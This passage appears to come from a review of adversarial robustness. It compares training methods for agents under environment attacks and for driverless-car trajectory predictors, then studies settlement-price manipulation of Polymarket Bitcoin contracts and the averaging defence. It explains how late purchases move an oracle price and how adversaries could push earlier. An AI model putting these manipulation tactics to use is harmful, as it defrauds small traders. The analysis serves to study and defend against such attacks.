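| Training | No changes | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, extended | 374 | 46 | 18 |
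| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Ordinary, from varied kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL lowered the normal score by a third and gave little protection, which suggests that robustness against input attacks doesn't carry over to state attacks. Most of BAT's advantage under attack came from training in a variety of kitchens. Ordinary training with the same variety reached a score of 129 and beat BAT in two of the six kitchens. BAT also raised the score in the normal kitchen. The BAT agent still lost 61% of its score under attack, and nobody has shown how well it would do against an adversary who kept moving objects during the game.

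Cao and colleagues trained a trajectory predictor for driverless cars on attacks that stay within a vehicle's physical limits, and reported a 54% gain in robustness. Training on attacks from the earlier position search worked much worse, perhaps because many of those paths were unrealistic.

Training of this kind may make a predictor slower to recognise real manoeuvres. If the training data pair an altered past with the recorded future, as the attack does, the predictor learns to disregard small swerves, which may be the start of a lane change. Average accuracy can hide this problem because most driving is uneventful. It can even improve, as it did for two of Anand and Pappas's forecasters. An assessor should therefore compare the predictor's errors on real lane changes before and after training.

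### Measuring over a longer period

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) shows what can happen in a real market when a defender changes the quantity that the adversary wants to move. It studies bets on Bitcoin's price on Polymarket. Traders push a real environment, and the price data that settle the bets are accurate. However, the traders target a settlement price rather than a forecast, so they don't deceive any predictor.

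Polymarket's five-minute contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the close is at least as high as it was at the start, and nothing otherwise. A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to raise the price to that level. The Chainlink service supplies the price by combining data from many exchanges. A large purchase on one exchange can still move the combined price far enough, because traders who exploit price gaps keep the exchanges' prices close together.

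After the contract launched in February 2026, net buying or selling on the exchange Binance rose by 50% in the last ten seconds before settlement, relative to the rest of the five minutes and to the period before such contracts existed. The final price move then tended to partly reverse within ten seconds. News would explain a burst of trading, but not the reversal.

Dai and colleagues examined the 10% of contracts whose trading in the last ten seconds was most lopsided compared with earlier trading in the same contract. In some of these, the market price ten seconds before the close implied at least a 90% chance for one side, and the late trading went against that side. These favourites lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary contracts. Across the full 10%, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in about two months, mostly at the expense of small traders. Dai and colleagues selected these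 accounts partly by their profits in the same contracts, so the total may include some luck.

The fifteen-minute contract settled on the same price feed but showed little sign of manipulation. Late trading rose by 7%, with no reversal afterward. Over a longer period the price has more time to move away from the line, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the bet.

In August 2026 Polymarket replaced the single closing price with an average, which from August 14 covered the last 60 seconds. It also made the starting price an average. The table compares the five-minute contract before and after the change. An underdog is a side that the market gave at most a 10% chance, measured ten seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one.

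| | Single price, February–April | Single price, May–August | 60-second average, August–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trading in the last ten seconds | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Underdog wins after a large push in its favour | 34.2% | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Underdog wins in ordinary contracts | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Dai and colleagues also followed 921 accounts that had profited from contracts with large pushes shortly before the change. The accounts' combined profit per such contract fell from $3,168 to $6. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because accounts selected for past profits tend to do worse later. The underdog's win rate is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which accounts the researchers chose.

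A push in the last ten seconds moves a 60-second average by only a sixth as much as it moves a single price, but an adversary could respond by pushing earlier. Suppose the adversary has plenty of time to prepare and must move the average of the last six values instead of just the last value. By the push-energy formulas, the energy needed rises sixfold if pushes fade at once, 2.6-fold at a persistence of 0.5, and by only 10% at a persistence of 0.95. Averaging is therefore a weak defence in a persistent environment against an adversary who can start early.

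Yet Dai and colleagues found little sign that traders on Polymarket had moved their pushes earlier. The all-or-nothing payoff may explain this. Under the old rule, a trader could wait until the last seconds to see whether a push would change the result. Most of the average is fixed by then under the new rule, but pushing at the start of the minute risks paying for a push that turns out to be useless or too small. An adversary who gains from every small shift, as under Chen and Zhu's quadratic cost, would have less reason to wait.

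Dai and colleagues mention other measures. Settling at a random moment would make a brief push likely to miss. Capping the size of bets would reduce the gain from a successful push. Taxing Bitcoin trades near settlement would directly raise the cost of a push, but honest traders who happened to trade in that minute would have to pay the tax too.
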